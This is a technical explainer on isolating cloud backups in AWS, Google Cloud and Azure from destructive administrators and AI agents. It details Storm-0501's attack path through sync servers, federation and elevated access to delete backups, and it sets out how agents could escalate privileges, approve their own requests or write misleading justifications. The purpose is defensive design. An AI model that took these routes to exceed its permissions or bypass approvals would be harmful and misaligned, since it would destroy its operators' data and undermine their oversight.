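AWS (2025) announced on 6 November that customers could encrypt air-gapped vaults with their own keys. Regulated companies had asked for this because some rules require them to control their encryption. The change also lets whoever administers the key make every backup in the vault unreadable without changing the vault or its lock, which the vault had previously prevented.

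AWS tells customers to guard three operations on an encryption key: disabling it, scheduling its deletion and rewriting the policy that controls who may use it. Only deletion has a waiting period. The other two take effect almost at once, although an authorized administrator can reverse them. Customers cannot move an existing vault to a safer key, because AWS fixes the choice of key when they create the vault.

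AWS still recommends AWS-owned keys. If a company's rules require a customer-managed key, AWS advises keeping it in an account in a second organization used only for recovery. It advises using a key from the vault's own account only for testing. A key in the production account would give a production agent the power the vault was meant to remove.

AWS also publishes a sample policy that denies these key operations unless the user has signed in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. This would stop an agent that had found a plain access key on disk. It may not stop one that uses a developer's session, since the developer may already have entered the code.

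### Two agents compared

The table applies when the firm created its backup account inside the organization and left OrganizationAccountAccessRole in place, production is an ordinary member account, and no credential in production can sign in to the backup account. Each agent has full administrator rights in its own account.

| Operation | Agent in the production account | Agent in the management account |
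|---|---|---|
| Delete recovery points in an unlocked production vault | Yes | Yes, through a role in production |
| Delete copies in an unlocked vault in the backup account | No | Yes, after detaching any SCP that forbids it |
| Delete copies from that vault once a compliance lock is final | No | No |
| Shorten retention of future copies | Yes, unless an organization-wide policy sets it; never below the vault's minimum | Yes, but never below the vault's minimum |
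| Stop new copies | Yes, for production | Yes, for every account at once |
| Delete a customer-managed key in the backup account | No | Yes, after 7 to 30 days |
| Detach or switch off SCPs | No | Yes |
| Close the backup account | No | Yes; AWS deletes its backups after 90 days |
| Delete recovery points early from an air-gapped vault | No | No |
| Cut off access to an air-gapped vault | Only if production owns the vault, by closing the account | Yes, by closing whichever member account owns it |

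The production agent can stop future copies but cannot harm those already in the backup account. The management agent can reach nearly everything, and copies survive only if a compliance lock or an AWS-owned key protects them. Even those are lost if the agent closes the account and the firm doesn't notice within 90 days. No agent needs administrator rights in the management account for everyday development, so the easiest protection is to keep that account's credentials off every machine where agents work.

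### The equivalent in Google Cloud

Google Cloud groups resources into projects, which are roughly equivalent to AWS accounts, and places the projects under an organization. Anyone with the Organization Administrator role can grant roles on any project in the organization, including to themselves, so an agent with this role could make itself an administrator of a separate backup project. The super administrators of the company's Google directory have even more power, because they can assign the Organization Administrator role.

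Google's Backup and DR Service has a backup vault with a minimum enforced retention period. Nobody can delete a recovery point before that period ends, and Google keeps the data in a project that it manages itself. The owner can also lock the period so that no administrator can shorten it for later backups. Without this lock, an agent with enough rights could shorten the period for new recovery points, though existing ones would keep their protection. In AWS's air-gapped vault, the lock is not optional.

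As with AWS, a firm has to consider the project that holds the vault as well as the vault itself. Google normally allows 30 days to restore a shut-down project, compared with the 90 days AWS allows for a closed account. The firm should therefore keep the vault in a different project from production and give nobody in production the right to shut that project down.

### A second organization at the same provider

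A second AWS organization has its own management account, so an administrator of the first cannot close the second's accounts or change its policies. Getting backups into the second organization takes more work because AWS Backup does not copy between organizations. A customer described this limit on AWS re:Post after trying to send backups from one organization to a vault shared by another. The firm can instead share its air-gapped vault with an account in the second organization. The documentation is inconsistent on whether that account can copy the recovery points or only restore them. Either way, the account can restore the data and then back it up itself.

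That last step is necessary for real independence because sharing a vault gives the second organization access to it but leaves it in an account that belongs to the first. If someone closes that account and nobody acts within 90 days, the shared access ends and the backups are lost.

Even with its own backups, the second organization depends on AWS for several things:

- Billing. Two organizations that pay with the same card can both fall behind when the card expires. The firm would need to pay from separate sources to avoid this.
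- Support. If the firm loses control of both organizations, it has to prove its identity to the same support department for each, perhaps with the same documents and email domain.
- Sign-in, if both organizations use AWS's shared sign-in service with the same identity provider behind it.
- The provider's own errors, which no arrangement of accounts can prevent.

Errors of this kind are rare, but Google Cloud made one when it suspended Railway's account in May 2026. Two years earlier, it had deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google's staff had left a setting blank when they created the private cloud, which gave it a fixed term, and an automated process deleted it when the term ended. UniSuper's administrators had not requested the deletion, so restricting their permissions could not have prevented it. The fund recovered with the help of backups, including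 some it kept with another provider.

### A copy at another provider

A copy at a second provider is the only arrangement here that survives both a destructive administrator of the management account and a serious mistake by AWS. The site geek.co.il recommended this in 2014. It is simple but still less common than one might expect, mainly because of the cost and work involved.

AWS charges for data that leaves its network. Its list price from the main US regions has long been about 9 cents per gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes a month, so sending out a one-terabyte database costs about $90, plus the second provider's storage charges. Sending a complete copy every night would cost about $2,700 a month, but most firms would send a full copy occasionally and only the changes in between. The small firm's customer database is probably a few gigabytes, in which case the transfer costs less than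 a dollar and price is not a reason to avoid it.

The format is a bigger obstacle because RDS snapshots and recovery points in AWS vaults work only inside AWS. The firm has to export the database in a form that other systems can read, and then arrange somewhere to run it. If the application also depends on AWS's queues, sign-in or file storage, the exported database will not restore the service by itself, but the firm will still have its data, which Code Spaces did not.

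The second copy's independence depends on its credentials. The job that sends the exports needs a key to the second provider's storage, and if it runs in production, an agent there can probably find that key, as the PocketOS agent found its token. The key should therefore allow adding new files but not deleting or overwriting old ones, and the storage should have its own retention lock in case someone grants too many permissions by mistake. The second provider's administrator login needs a separate password and second factor, and a recovery email address on a domain that does not depend on AWS. Someone also has to be able to find that login when the company's AWS accounts, and any password manager or documents hosted there, are unavailable.

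## Storm-0501: one sign-in system across separate tenants

A separate backup account protects little if whoever controls the company's sign-in system can also sign in to that account. On 27 August 2025, Microsoft described an attack in which a group it calls Storm-0501 used control of sign-in to cross from one cloud tenant to another and delete backups in Azure. Microsoft does not name the victim, a large enterprise with several subsidiaries.

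Storm-0501 has been active since 2021, when it used ransomware against US school districts. Microsoft's *Storm-0501* (2024) described its move from office networks into the cloud. In 2025 the group destroyed cloud data without installing malicious software there, by using an administrator's rights to run Azure's ordinary delete operations. Sherrod DeGrippo of Microsoft, speaking in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure*, expected other groups to adopt the technique.

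### Links between the tenants

Each subsidiary had its own domain in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory software for office networks. A domain is a set of users and machines under common administrators. The company had linked its domains with trusts, which let users from one domain sign in to systems in another. Different subsidiaries also had separate Azure tenants, so their administrators would have looked independent on an organization chart.

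Directory synchronization connected the office domains to the cloud. A program called Entra Connect, running on a server inside the company, copies users, groups and devices from Active Directory into Entra ID so that staff can use one password for both. In its most common mode, it also copies a hash of each password, a scrambled form that Entra ID uses to check sign-ins. Resetting a password in Active Directory therefore changes the cloud password too.

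Some of the company's domains synchronized to more than one tenant. Each Entra Connect server can synchronize to only one tenant, but a reply in the Microsoft forum thread *Azure AD Connect* explains that several servers can each copy the same user to a different tenant. An auditor who finds one synchronization server per tenant therefore learns little about separation, because the product requires that arrangement.

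### From the first tenant to the second

At the start of Microsoft's report, the intruders already had administrator rights over one domain and had taken over a synchronization server that lacked Microsoft's security monitoring. The server's own cloud account let them list the first tenant's users, roles and resources. They then tried to sign in as several privileged users. They probably had valid passwords, but the tenant also required a second factor (multifactor authentication), and every attempt failed.

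The intruders moved to another domain and took over its synchronization server, which fed a different tenant. There they found a service account with no second factor and the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra ID. The account was synchronized from Active Directory, so the intruders could reset its password in the office domain and wait for the new one to sync to the cloud. When they signed in, Entra ID prompted them to register a second factor, and they registered their own.

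One rule still kept the intruders out of the Azure portal by allowing this account to sign in only from a machine joined to both the office domain and Entra ID. They tried several company devices before they found a server that qualified. A device rule works well against a stranger with a stolen password, but is much less effective once an intruder controls the company's machines.

Once inside, the intruders registered their own tenant as a federated domain. The victim's tenant then accepted sign-ins confirmed by the intruders' tenant, which let them impersonate almost any user. Changing the stolen account's password would not have stopped these sign-ins.

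### From Global Administrator to owner of every subscription

Entra ID and Azure have separate roles, and a role in one normally grants nothing in the other, so a Global Administrator may be unable to delete an Azure snapshot. But Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes an Entra ID setting that any Global Administrator can switch on to give themselves the User Access Administrator role over every subscription in the tenant. That role can assign other roles, so the administrator can then make themselves Owner of each subscription. Storm-0501 switched on this setting and then made itself Owner.

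Microsoft offers this setting so that a company can still recover a subscription whose only owner has left. *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited* describes the setting as an intentional emergency option, but warns that a company that guards the Global Administrator role poorly could lose control of systems in all its Azure subscriptions.

A firm that checks only the role assignments on its backup subscription might find two backup administrators and overlook six Global Administrators who could give themselves the same access within minutes. It should also check for old elevations, because even where a company grants the Global Administrator role for only a few hours at a time, the extra Azure access remains after the role expires unless the user switches it off. Microsoft records each elevation in the directory activity log, so an alert that watches only the standard activity log would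 miss it.

Moving backups to another subscription in the same tenant does not block this attack path. Microsoft says that a Global Administrator "always has access to everything within the tenant" and recommends separate tenants for environments that must not share administrators. Azure's Resource Guard, which requires a second approval, is also weaker if one Global Administrator controls both the backup vault and the Resource Guard.

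### What the intruders deleted and what survived

The intruders first copied the company's data to their own systems, which no backup can undo. They then deleted disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points, storage accounts and the containers that Azure Backup uses to group protected machines. The Owner role could delete both the snapshots and the Azure Backup containers, which the company may have thought of as separate defences.

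Some deletions failed at first because of resource locks and immutability policies. A resource lock blocks deletion, whatever the user's permissions, until someone removes it. An immutability policy stops anyone overwriting or deleting stored data. The intruders removed several of each and continued deleting. An agent with the Owner role could do the same, because that role includes permission to remove a lock.

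Other immutability policies held, so the intruders could not delete the data they protected. Microsoft does not explain why the intruders could remove some policies but not others. The most likely reason is that Azure lets customers leave a policy unlocked while they test it, and administrators can delete only unlocked policies. Anyone relying on these policies should therefore check that each one is locked.

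The intruders tried to encrypt the data they couldn't delete, using a key they created in the victim's Azure environment and then deleted. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default, so the victim could retrieve it. Recovery might have failed if the intruders had used a key held somewhere the victim couldn't reach. Microsoft recommends purge protection, which stops even an administrator from permanently destroying a deleted key during those 90 days.

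The attackers demanded money through Microsoft Teams, using one of the compromised accounts. A company planning for this kind of incident needs a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the same sign-in system. Microsoft does not report how much data the victim recovered.

### When two tenants are separate

Two tenants are separate only if they share no identities, synchronization servers or administrators' devices, and different people control each tenant's servers and devices. Storm-0501's victim had a synchronization server for each tenant, but trusts between its domains let the intruders move from one server to the other.

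In a June 2026 guide, Microsoft (2026) warns that synchronizing an office account into several tenants can spread a compromise to all of them, and that a badly scoped office group can grant access across tenants. It concludes that the connection to office systems "can become a bridge that bypasses tenant boundaries". Microsoft's companion guide to critical systems (2026) recommends local accounts with their own credentials for maximum isolation, and suggests giving their users separate devices. Microsoft's *Best practices for all isolation architectures* advises against any Active Directory trust between an isolated environment and any other. Joining a backup server to the production Windows domain breaks the same rule.

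Companies with no office domain can still connect their tenants by accident. An administrator may sign in to the second tenant with a guest account from the production tenant, or manage its resources through Azure Lighthouse, a cross-tenant management tool that Microsoft mentions as an option for test environments. With cross-tenant synchronization, the home tenant's administrators still manage each user's credentials and second factors (Microsoft, 2026). If production is the home tenant, its administrators can reset the credentials of the people who manage the backups.

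Microsoft added another way to connect tenants in March 2026. *Microsoft Entra Tenant Governance* (Dadzie, 2026) describes how a central tenant can administer others. A firm links a group in the central tenant to an administrator role in each governed tenant, and the group's members need no account there. A tenant made through this feature has the link from creation, much as a new AWS member account starts with OrganizationAccountAccessRole. A firm that creates its backup tenant this way from production should end the governance relationship before storing anything in the tenant. Otherwise, an agent that can add members to the linked production group can make itself an administrator of the backup tenant.

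### What Microsoft has changed since the attack

Since 1 July 2026, Entra ID has blocked one way of taking over an administrator's account through synchronization. When a new user arrives from Active Directory, Entra ID looks for a cloud user with the same stored identifier. If it finds one, Active Directory takes over that account, which Microsoft calls a hard match. If password synchronization is on, the Active Directory password also replaces the cloud one. Entra ID can now refuse the match if the cloud user holds or is eligible for a privileged Entra role (Microsoft, 2026, *Configure Microsoft Entra Connect for an existing tenant*).

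This would not have stopped Storm-0501, because the account it used was already synchronized. Microsoft (2026) says synchronization continues unchanged for accounts matched earlier. A company with a synchronized Global Administrator has to remove the role or convert the account to cloud-only, an option Microsoft introduced in early 2026. Microsoft also advises giving synchronized accounts no more privileges in Microsoft 365 than an ordinary user has.

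The new block checks Entra roles, but someone who can delete backups may have only an Azure role such as Backup Contributor. Entra ID would probably treat that person as an ordinary user and allow the match. Customers can switch off matching altogether, and Microsoft advises them to do so unless they need it to take over cloud-only accounts.

When the block stops a legitimate match, Microsoft says to remove the person's role, complete the match and then restore the role. An agent told to clear the error could follow those instructions correctly and give the office directory control of an administrator's password.

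Microsoft has also restricted the synchronization account's permissions and moved synchronization to a dedicated application. Microsoft (2026) required customers to upgrade their servers by 30 September. These changes should make a compromised server less useful to intruders, but password synchronization still has to carry legitimate resets to the cloud. In May, Microsoft (2026) described another group, Storm-2949, that abused password resets and then stole data from Microsoft 365 and Azure.

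### One sign-in for two AWS accounts

A firm can create a similar path in AWS through IAM Identity Center, the shared sign-in service, although AWS has no role quite like Global Administrator. Identity Center takes its users from one source, such as Entra ID, and gives them permissions in chosen AWS accounts. Each AWS organization has one Identity Center instance that grants access to accounts, and that instance always belongs to the management account.

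Suppose the small firm's staff use it to reach both production and backup, and a group in Entra ID has administrator rights in the backup account. Anyone who can add members to that group can become a backup administrator without any permission in AWS. AWS's *Delegated administration* warns of this problem for the management account and advises customers to assign individual users there instead of groups. The same advice makes sense for a backup account, but it doesn't prevent someone from resetting an assigned user's password.

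The firm could go further and give nobody access to the backup account through Identity Center. This works only if the management account's administrators don't sign in through Identity Center either. Otherwise, whoever controls Entra ID can sign in as one of them and create a new assignment to the backup account.

AWS lets the management account delegate most Identity Center administration to a member account. If the firm delegated it to the production account, an agent with administrator rights there could assign a user to the backup account. The agent might also create a provisioning token, which lets an outside program change users and groups. A copy of that token left in a configuration file would give an agent the same kind of opportunity the PocketOS agent had. AWS publishes a sample service control policy that stops the delegated account from creating these tokens.

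Two AWS launches in 2026 made shared sign-in more convenient and a little harder to audit. In June, AWS (2026) let approved applications obtain account credentials for a user who had already signed in at an outside identity provider, without a second sign-in. In August, AWS (2026) introduced account access manager, which connects Identity Center users to roles that already exist in the organization's accounts. A delegated member account can also manage those assignments (AWS, *Delegated administration*). An auditor now has to check both account access manager and Identity Center's own permission sets.

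Direct federation avoids this because, of the three sign-in methods AWS compares, it is the only one that applies to a single account. Each account can trust a different provider, according to AWS's *SEC02-BP04 Rely on a centralized identity provider*. The firm could therefore connect its backup account to a second provider and leave that account out of Identity Center, while protecting the management account in the same way.

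### An agent that administers sign-in

Companies can already give agents this kind of work. *AWS Identity Center* describes how agents built on Sim's platform can assign and revoke access to AWS accounts using a saved AWS credential. The agents can also report who has access to an account, which would be useful in an audit. But each lookup covers only one set of permissions, so an agent that stops after the first could miss people who have access through another set.

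In September 2026, Microsoft reported agent-driven cloud attacks by a criminal group it calls Storm-3168. The group used compromised service principals, the identities that programs use to sign in.

An agent doing ordinary access administration could reach the backups in several ways:

| What the agent can do in production's sign-in system | Effect on the backups | Separation that removes the route |
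|---|---|---|
| Reset a backup administrator's password and second factor | The agent can sign in as that person | Backup logins at a second provider, with different people handling resets |
| Add a user to a group | The user gains any backup role that the group carries | No backup roles for groups that production manages |
| Add a federated domain | Whoever controls the domain can sign in as almost any user in the tenant | A backup tenant that accepts no sign-ins from production's tenant |
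| Use a Global Administrator's power to take over subscriptions | The agent can become Owner of the backup subscription | A backup tenant with its own Global Administrators |
| Assign access through Identity Center | The agent can give a user administrator rights in the backup account | A second AWS organization with its own sign-in |
| Disable users | Backup administrators cannot sign in to restore anything | Logins at a second provider, including an emergency account |

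The agent needs the right permissions for each of these. If it can only reset a password, multifactor authentication may still stop it, as it stopped Storm-0501 in the first tenant. A physical security key gives less protection if the agent can register a new second factor for the same person.

The accident in the last row is probably the most likely. Backup administrators should rarely need their privileged logins, so an agent told to disable unused accounts could disable them, and people might not notice until they need to restore a backup.

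### Whether to run a second identity provider

AWS argues for a single identity provider and rates the risk of not having one as high. When the provider takes its information from the personnel system, someone who leaves the company loses access everywhere at once. The same multifactor rules apply to everyone, and investigators have one sign-in log to read. With separate providers, a former employee's login can keep working because one administrator forgot to remove it.

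The Storm-0501 attack partly supports this argument. The first tenant's multifactor rules worked, but the second tenant had a Global Administrator with no second factor, and patchy monitoring helped the intruders avoid detection. In CyberScoop's *Microsoft details Storm-0501’s focus on ransomware in the cloud*, DeGrippo recommended "unified visibility and controls" for companies that mix office and cloud systems. Dadzie warns that neglected tenants often lack basic protections and give attackers a way into production. The victim administered its tenants separately but left them connected, so it had the disadvantages of both approaches.

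With a second tenant, the company also has to pay for duplicate licences, monitor another set of logs and check that security settings stay consistent across both tenants. Microsoft advises companies to confirm that they need a new tenant before creating one, because it adds significant complexity.

These drawbacks depend heavily on how many people use the second provider. A checklist step is enough to make sure leavers are removed by hand when there are three backup administrators, though it would be unworkable for three thousand employees. Most backup work doesn't need the separate login. Staff can monitor jobs and restore data through the shared provider, using roles that cannot delete backups or change retention. The second provider can also send copies of its sign-in log to the central security team, which can then monitor all sign-ins in one place without gaining any control over the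 backup accounts.

A firm with no one to maintain a second provider might hire an outside company to hold the most powerful roles, which Microsoft suggests for reducing insider risk. If that is also too much, a locked vault in a well-run shared system is probably safer than an unlocked one in an unmaintained tenant.

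## Azure Resource Guard and AWS approval teams

Storm-0501 needed only one administrator's login to delete the backups it could reach. Under multi-person authorization, a single login is not enough, because one or more other people must approve an operation before it runs. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) formalizes this rule in control CP-9(7), which requires "dual authorization" before anyone deletes or destroys backups. Each organization decides which backups the control covers.

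This control requires two qualified people to carry out the deletion, both with enough expertise to judge whether it follows the organization's policies. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion. Two AI agents approving each other's requests would not meet this standard, nor would one person with two logins. The control covers deletion and destruction but does not mention shortening retention or stopping new backups.

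Azure can require approval before someone deletes or weakens a backup. AWS requires approval before someone opens a vault from another account to recover the data, and relies on the vault's lock to prevent deletion.

### Two permissions for one deletion

Azure's feature depends on a Resource Guard, a separate Azure object with its own permissions. Once a company links a vault to a guard, anyone requesting certain operations on the vault also needs permission on the guard. Microsoft made this generally available for Recovery Services vaults, one of Azure's two vault types, in July 2022 (Raghuvanshi, *Azure Backup*, 2022).

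Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* divides the work between a backup administrator, who runs the vault, and a security administrator, who owns the guard. Suppose the backup administrator wants to delete the backups of a retired server:

1. During setup, the security administrator creates the guard and gives the backup administrator the Reader role on it. The backup administrator can then link the vault to the guard.
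2. When the server retires, the backup administrator asks for the Backup MUA Operator role on the guard. MUA stands for multi-user authorization, Microsoft's name for the feature.
3. The security administrator reviews the request and grants the role for a limited time.
4. The backup administrator sends the deletion request. Azure checks for permission on both the vault and the guard, and refuses the request if either is missing.
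5. The role expires, or the security administrator removes it by hand.

Microsoft recommends handling the temporary role through Privileged Identity Management (PIM), its tool for granting roles for a fixed period.

Journey of the Geek's *Protecting Azure Backups with Resource Guard* (2022) describes a test in which a user had extensive rights over a vault but not over its Resource Guard, which was in another tenant. Azure blocked the user from performing an operation that the guard protected. Azure would also have blocked an agent with the same rights.

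However, the security administrator approves a role for a period, not a single deletion. Until the role expires, the backup administrator can perform any protected operation, probably on every vault linked to that guard. If the role was approved for deleting the retired server's backups, an agent using the administrator's session could therefore also delete those of the live customer database. Companies can limit this risk by keeping the period short and giving their most important vault its own guard.

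### What the guard covers

Microsoft lists eight protected operations. The security administrator can exclude six of them, and an exclusion applies to every vault linked to the guard.

| Protected operation | Mandatory? | What it lets someone do |
|---|---|---|
| Disable soft delete or security features | **Yes** | Remove the period in which deleted backups are recoverable |
| Remove MUA protection | **Yes** | Unlink the vault from its guard |
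| Delete protection | No | Stop backing up an item and delete its existing backups |
| Modify protection | No | Move an item to a policy with shorter retention or less frequent backups |
| Modify policy | No | Shorten retention or reduce backup frequency in an existing policy |
| Get backup security PIN | No | Change the security PIN for MARS, Microsoft's backup program for individual machines |
| Stop backup and retain data | No | Stop new backups but keep the old ones |
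| Disable immutability | No | Remove the vault's block on early deletion, if nobody has locked it |

Microsoft's training material lists three more optional operations: changing the vault's encryption settings, deleting the containers that hold backups from office servers, and restoring data. It says every optional operation except restoring is protected by default.

Azure Resource Guard's approval requirement for deleting backups is optional. If a security administrator excludes deletion for convenience, an agent with the backup administrator's login can delete backups without approval. Soft delete should still keep them recoverable for a while, since the agent would need approval to turn it off. An auditor should check the guard's list of exclusions as well as whether the guard exists.

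The guard covers only backups in a vault. It does not stop an agent from deleting the live database, the virtual machine, or disk snapshots kept outside a vault. Storm-0501 deleted such snapshots, among other things. Changing a vault's encryption settings can require approval, but neither list includes deleting the encryption key.

New vaults start without a Resource Guard. An agent that sets up backups for a new project could create an unprotected vault and correctly report that backups are running. Microsoft provides built-in policies that report vaults without multi-user authorization but do not block their creation.

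### Where to put the guard

A company can put the Resource Guard in the same subscription as the vault, in another subscription, or in another tenant. Microsoft rates these options as giving the least, medium and maximum isolation, respectively.

Putting the Resource Guard in the same subscription as the vault is the easiest setup, but the subscription's Owner then controls both. An agent with the Owner role could give itself the Backup MUA Operator role and then delete the backups. This setup protects only against someone with narrower rights, such as a backup administrator with no role at the subscription level.

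Putting the Resource Guard in a second subscription prevents the Owner of the first from changing it, but a Global Administrator still can, by using the setting that Storm-0501 used to take over subscriptions. Putting the guard in another tenant prevents that administrator from changing it too, provided the two tenants really are separate.

Microsoft's training material recommends putting the Resource Guard in a different subscription, while its best-practice guidance recommends a different tenant. A second subscription is probably enough if a company's agents only manage production servers and databases, but if they also administer Entra ID, the company needs a second tenant.

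According to Microsoft's *Create a Resource Guard and enable Multi-user authorization in Azure Backup*, when the guard is in a second tenant, the backup administrator joins that tenant as a guest, and guests normally sign in with their home account. Whoever controls sign-in in production can therefore request the role as the backup administrator and use it once someone approves. They cannot approve the request themselves if the security administrator has a local account in the guard's tenant, but the second tenant adds very little protection if the security administrator is also a guest from production.

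A guard must also be in the same Azure region as its vault. A company with vaults in three regions needs at least three guards, and an exclusion on any of them is easy to overlook.

### Approvals that nobody gives

A company can follow all of these steps and still have no person approving requests. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* warns that PIM may have no approver by default, in which case it grants every request for the role automatically. An agent using the backup administrator's login could request the role, receive it at once and delete the backups.

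Microsoft recommends testing the setup by attempting a protected operation and checking that Azure refuses it. That test would miss this mistake, because Azure refuses the operation until somebody requests the role. A better test is to also request the role and check that the request stays pending until a person responds.

Anyone who already holds the Contributor, Backup MUA Admin or Backup MUA Operator role can also carry out protected operations without approval. The tutorial's warning covers only Contributor, so an auditor who relied on it could miss the other two. Contributor and Backup MUA Admin also let the holder delete the guard, which is why Microsoft advises granting only Backup MUA Operator.

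Microsoft accepts that in a small organization one person may be both backup administrator and security administrator, if they use a separate account for each role. Separate accounts help if someone steals one password, but they protect much less against an agent on that person's laptop, especially if both accounts are signed in. Using the security administrator's account only on a device where no agent runs would be safer.

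Microsoft treats approval as weaker than a lock. It rates a vault with only multi-user authorization "Fair" and one with locked immutability "Good", even without approvals. The top rating requires approvals plus either a lock or soft delete that nobody can switch off. This ranking makes sense because two people can approve a mistake, but they cannot override a lock. Microsoft adds that nobody can cancel an Azure subscription that contains a locked vault, because Azure requires the customer to delete everything in the subscription first. In AWS, a vault lock does not prevent anyone from closing the account.

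### AWS approval teams open a vault

AWS launched approval teams for logically air-gapped vaults in June 2025 so that companies can still access a vault after an intruder locks them out of the account that owns it (AWS, 2025). AWS says that even someone with root access to the account cannot prevent a recovery that the team approves.

The approval team cannot authorize early deletion, so even an agent that controlled every approver could not use their votes to delete a recovery point. It could, however, give another account access to the company's data, or remove the team from the vault, which would close the emergency route.

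AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends creating a second AWS organization just for recovery, with its own Identity Center and a recovery account. An administrator there invites between three and 20 approvers and sets the number of approvals required, which AWS says must be at least two. The team becomes active once everyone has accepted. The administrator then shares it with the recovery account and with the account that owns the vault, where another administrator attaches it to the vault. AWS warns customers to share the team before an incident, because they can share it during one only if they can still access the account that owns the team.

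In an emergency, someone in the recovery account requests access to the vault by giving the vault's full identifier. AWS advises keeping a copy of the identifier offline because the customer may no longer be able to look it up. The approvers receive an email and sign in to a web portal, which shows who made the request, which account it came from and any comments. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* gives an example with five approvers and a threshold of three. The request runs automatically as soon as the third person approves.

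AWS then creates a restore access vault in the recovery account. This vault is a read-only view of the original and holds no data that an agent could delete. Staff can restore from it, and AWS's *Administrator tasks* says they can also copy backups to other accounts in the recovery organization. Prompt copying matters because the copies would survive deletion of the original vault.

An approval team also makes the recovery account's access harder to remove, because the account that owns the vault has to ask the team before withdrawing it. With ordinary sharing, the owning account can withdraw access at any time, so an agent with administrator rights there could do so in one step.

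Attaching a team to a vault for the first time needs no approval, but changing the team later does. If the wrong team is available to the account, an agent with administrator rights could attach it to a new vault, and the company would need that team's consent to replace it. AWS publishes a sample service control policy that limits which teams anyone can attach. The simplest precaution is to attach the right team on the day the company creates the vault.

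### Why AWS recommends a second organization

AWS also describes a simpler arrangement that puts the vault account and the recovery account in one organization. This works if the company loses only the vault account. But the organization's management account then owns both the approval team and the service that approvers use to sign in. An agent with administrator rights in the management account could disable enough approvers to prevent a recovery, perhaps while cleaning up old users.

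A second organization avoids this problem if its sign-in is also independent. AWS recommends an identity provider from a different vendor. That provider needs accounts only for the approvers, so it takes far less work than running a second provider for the whole company, and it probably gives the most benefit for the effort of any measure in this setup.

AWS approval teams exist only in the Northern Virginia region, and vaults in other regions rely on it for approvals. Using a second organization doesn't remove this dependency. During an outage in Virginia, a company in Frankfurt could have to wait for service to return even if its vault is intact and its approvers are willing.

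### Operations that AWS still leaves out

By May 2026, AWS had added few operations to the list that approval teams can protect. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists four for AWS Backup: creating or removing a restore access vault, and attaching or detaching a team. In April, AWS (2026) extended approvals to its service for managing payment encryption keys, where a team can control the import of root certificates.

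None of these operations deletes a backup, shortens its retention, destroys an ordinary encryption key or closes an account, so a company cannot use an approval team to apply CP-9(7) to its database snapshots. It has to rely on vault locks or build its own process in which no single person or agent holds a credential that can delete the snapshots.

Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) describes a feature, released in August, that lets customers require a second administrator's approval before anyone disables multifactor authentication, manages certain encryption keys or changes the approval rules. Snowflake is a data platform, not a backup product, but a destructive administrator could use the same kinds of operation to get around a backup's protection.

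### One-time codes

Originally, an Identity Center administrator could reset an AWS approver's credentials, or change the system that checked the approver's sign-in, and then vote as that person. In February 2026, AWS began requiring a six-digit code, sent to the approver's registered email address, with each vote (AWS, 2026). The approver has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it. AWS announced the codes for air-gapped vaults on 27 May, and they apply automatically to existing teams (AWS, 2026).

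The code helps only if the Identity Center administrator cannot read the approvers' email. In many companies, the same Entra ID tenant controls both the mailboxes and the sign-in to AWS. Someone who can reset an approver's password in that tenant could open the mailbox, read the code and vote. A separate identity provider does not fix this if it sends its codes to the production mail system.

The codes also make email necessary for recovery. In 2025, AWS advised sharing the approval portal's link through other channels in case notices arrived late, but approvers must now receive an email before they can vote. An attack on a company's sign-in system may well also take down its email. Approvers therefore need mailboxes outside the production tenant, at a domain that will still work if the company loses its main accounts.

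### How many approvals to require

Suppose a company has five approvers, and an attacker or a misdirected agent has a 2% chance of gaining control of each one, independently of the others. If two approvals are enough, the chance of a false approval is 1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or about 0.38%. Requiring three approvals reduces the chance to about 0.008%.

If there is also a 1% chance that someone controls the identity provider all five approvers share, and can vote as any of them, the total probability with a threshold of two rises to 1% plus 99% of 0.38%, or about 1.38%.

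A higher threshold also makes it harder to collect enough genuine votes. The last column below assumes that each approver has an 80% chance of responding within a day. All these probabilities are illustrative.

| Approvals required out of five | False approval, separate compromises only | False approval, with a shared identity provider | Enough approvers respond in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.38% | 1.38% | 99.3% |
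| Three | 0.008% | 1.01% | 94.2% |
| Four | 0.00008% | 1.00% | 73.7% |

Requiring three approvals instead of two cuts the risk from separate compromises about fiftyfold, but the total risk by only about a quarter. Requiring a fourth barely changes the total risk and makes a failed recovery much more likely. The company would gain far more from removing the shared provider than from adding another approval. This is true whenever the risk from the shared provider is much larger than the chance of several separate compromises.

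It is also optimistic to assume that the five approvers are independent, because the same phishing email may reach all of them. If they all use the same AI assistant to manage their mail, one flaw in it could affect all five at once. One-time codes lower this shared risk only if the mailboxes are independent of the identity provider.

### Agents on either side of an approval

An agent with both requester and approver access can approve its own requests without any technical attack. This is most likely to happen when an administrator requests a change in one browser profile and approves it in another, and an agent can use both profiles. AWS advises that each user should have only one role: requester, administrator or approver. Companies should apply the same rule to machines, so that no laptop holds logins for two of those roles.

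An approver's own AI agent may also be a risk. Many people now let an agent read and sort their mail, which would include AWS's approval notices and codes. The agent would also need to be signed in to the portal, but a browser agent may already be. If its owner told it to deal with all outstanding requests, it could approve a request for access to a vault. The emailed code proves access to the mailbox, but not that a person made the decision. Approvers should not give agents access to the mailbox that receives the codes.

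An agent may also write the approval request. AWS asks requesters for a detailed justification so that approvers can understand the context and urgency. A language model can write that justification in seconds, and it will read just as well even if the agent has identified the wrong resource. Grigorev was in effect the approver at DataTalks.Club, and the agent's reasoning convinced him. A second person reading the same explanation might well have agreed.

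Approvers therefore need information that the agent did not supply. They can look up the vault or server, check what it contains, and call the person responsible. AWS recommends confirming each request through a separate channel. It runs a request automatically once there are enough approvals, so if three are required and three people vote quickly, the request will run while a fourth is still on the phone. Approvers also get no email about the result, so someone who approved by mistake may not find out for some time. A team can avoid both problems by agreeing that nobody votes until one of them has spoken to the requester.

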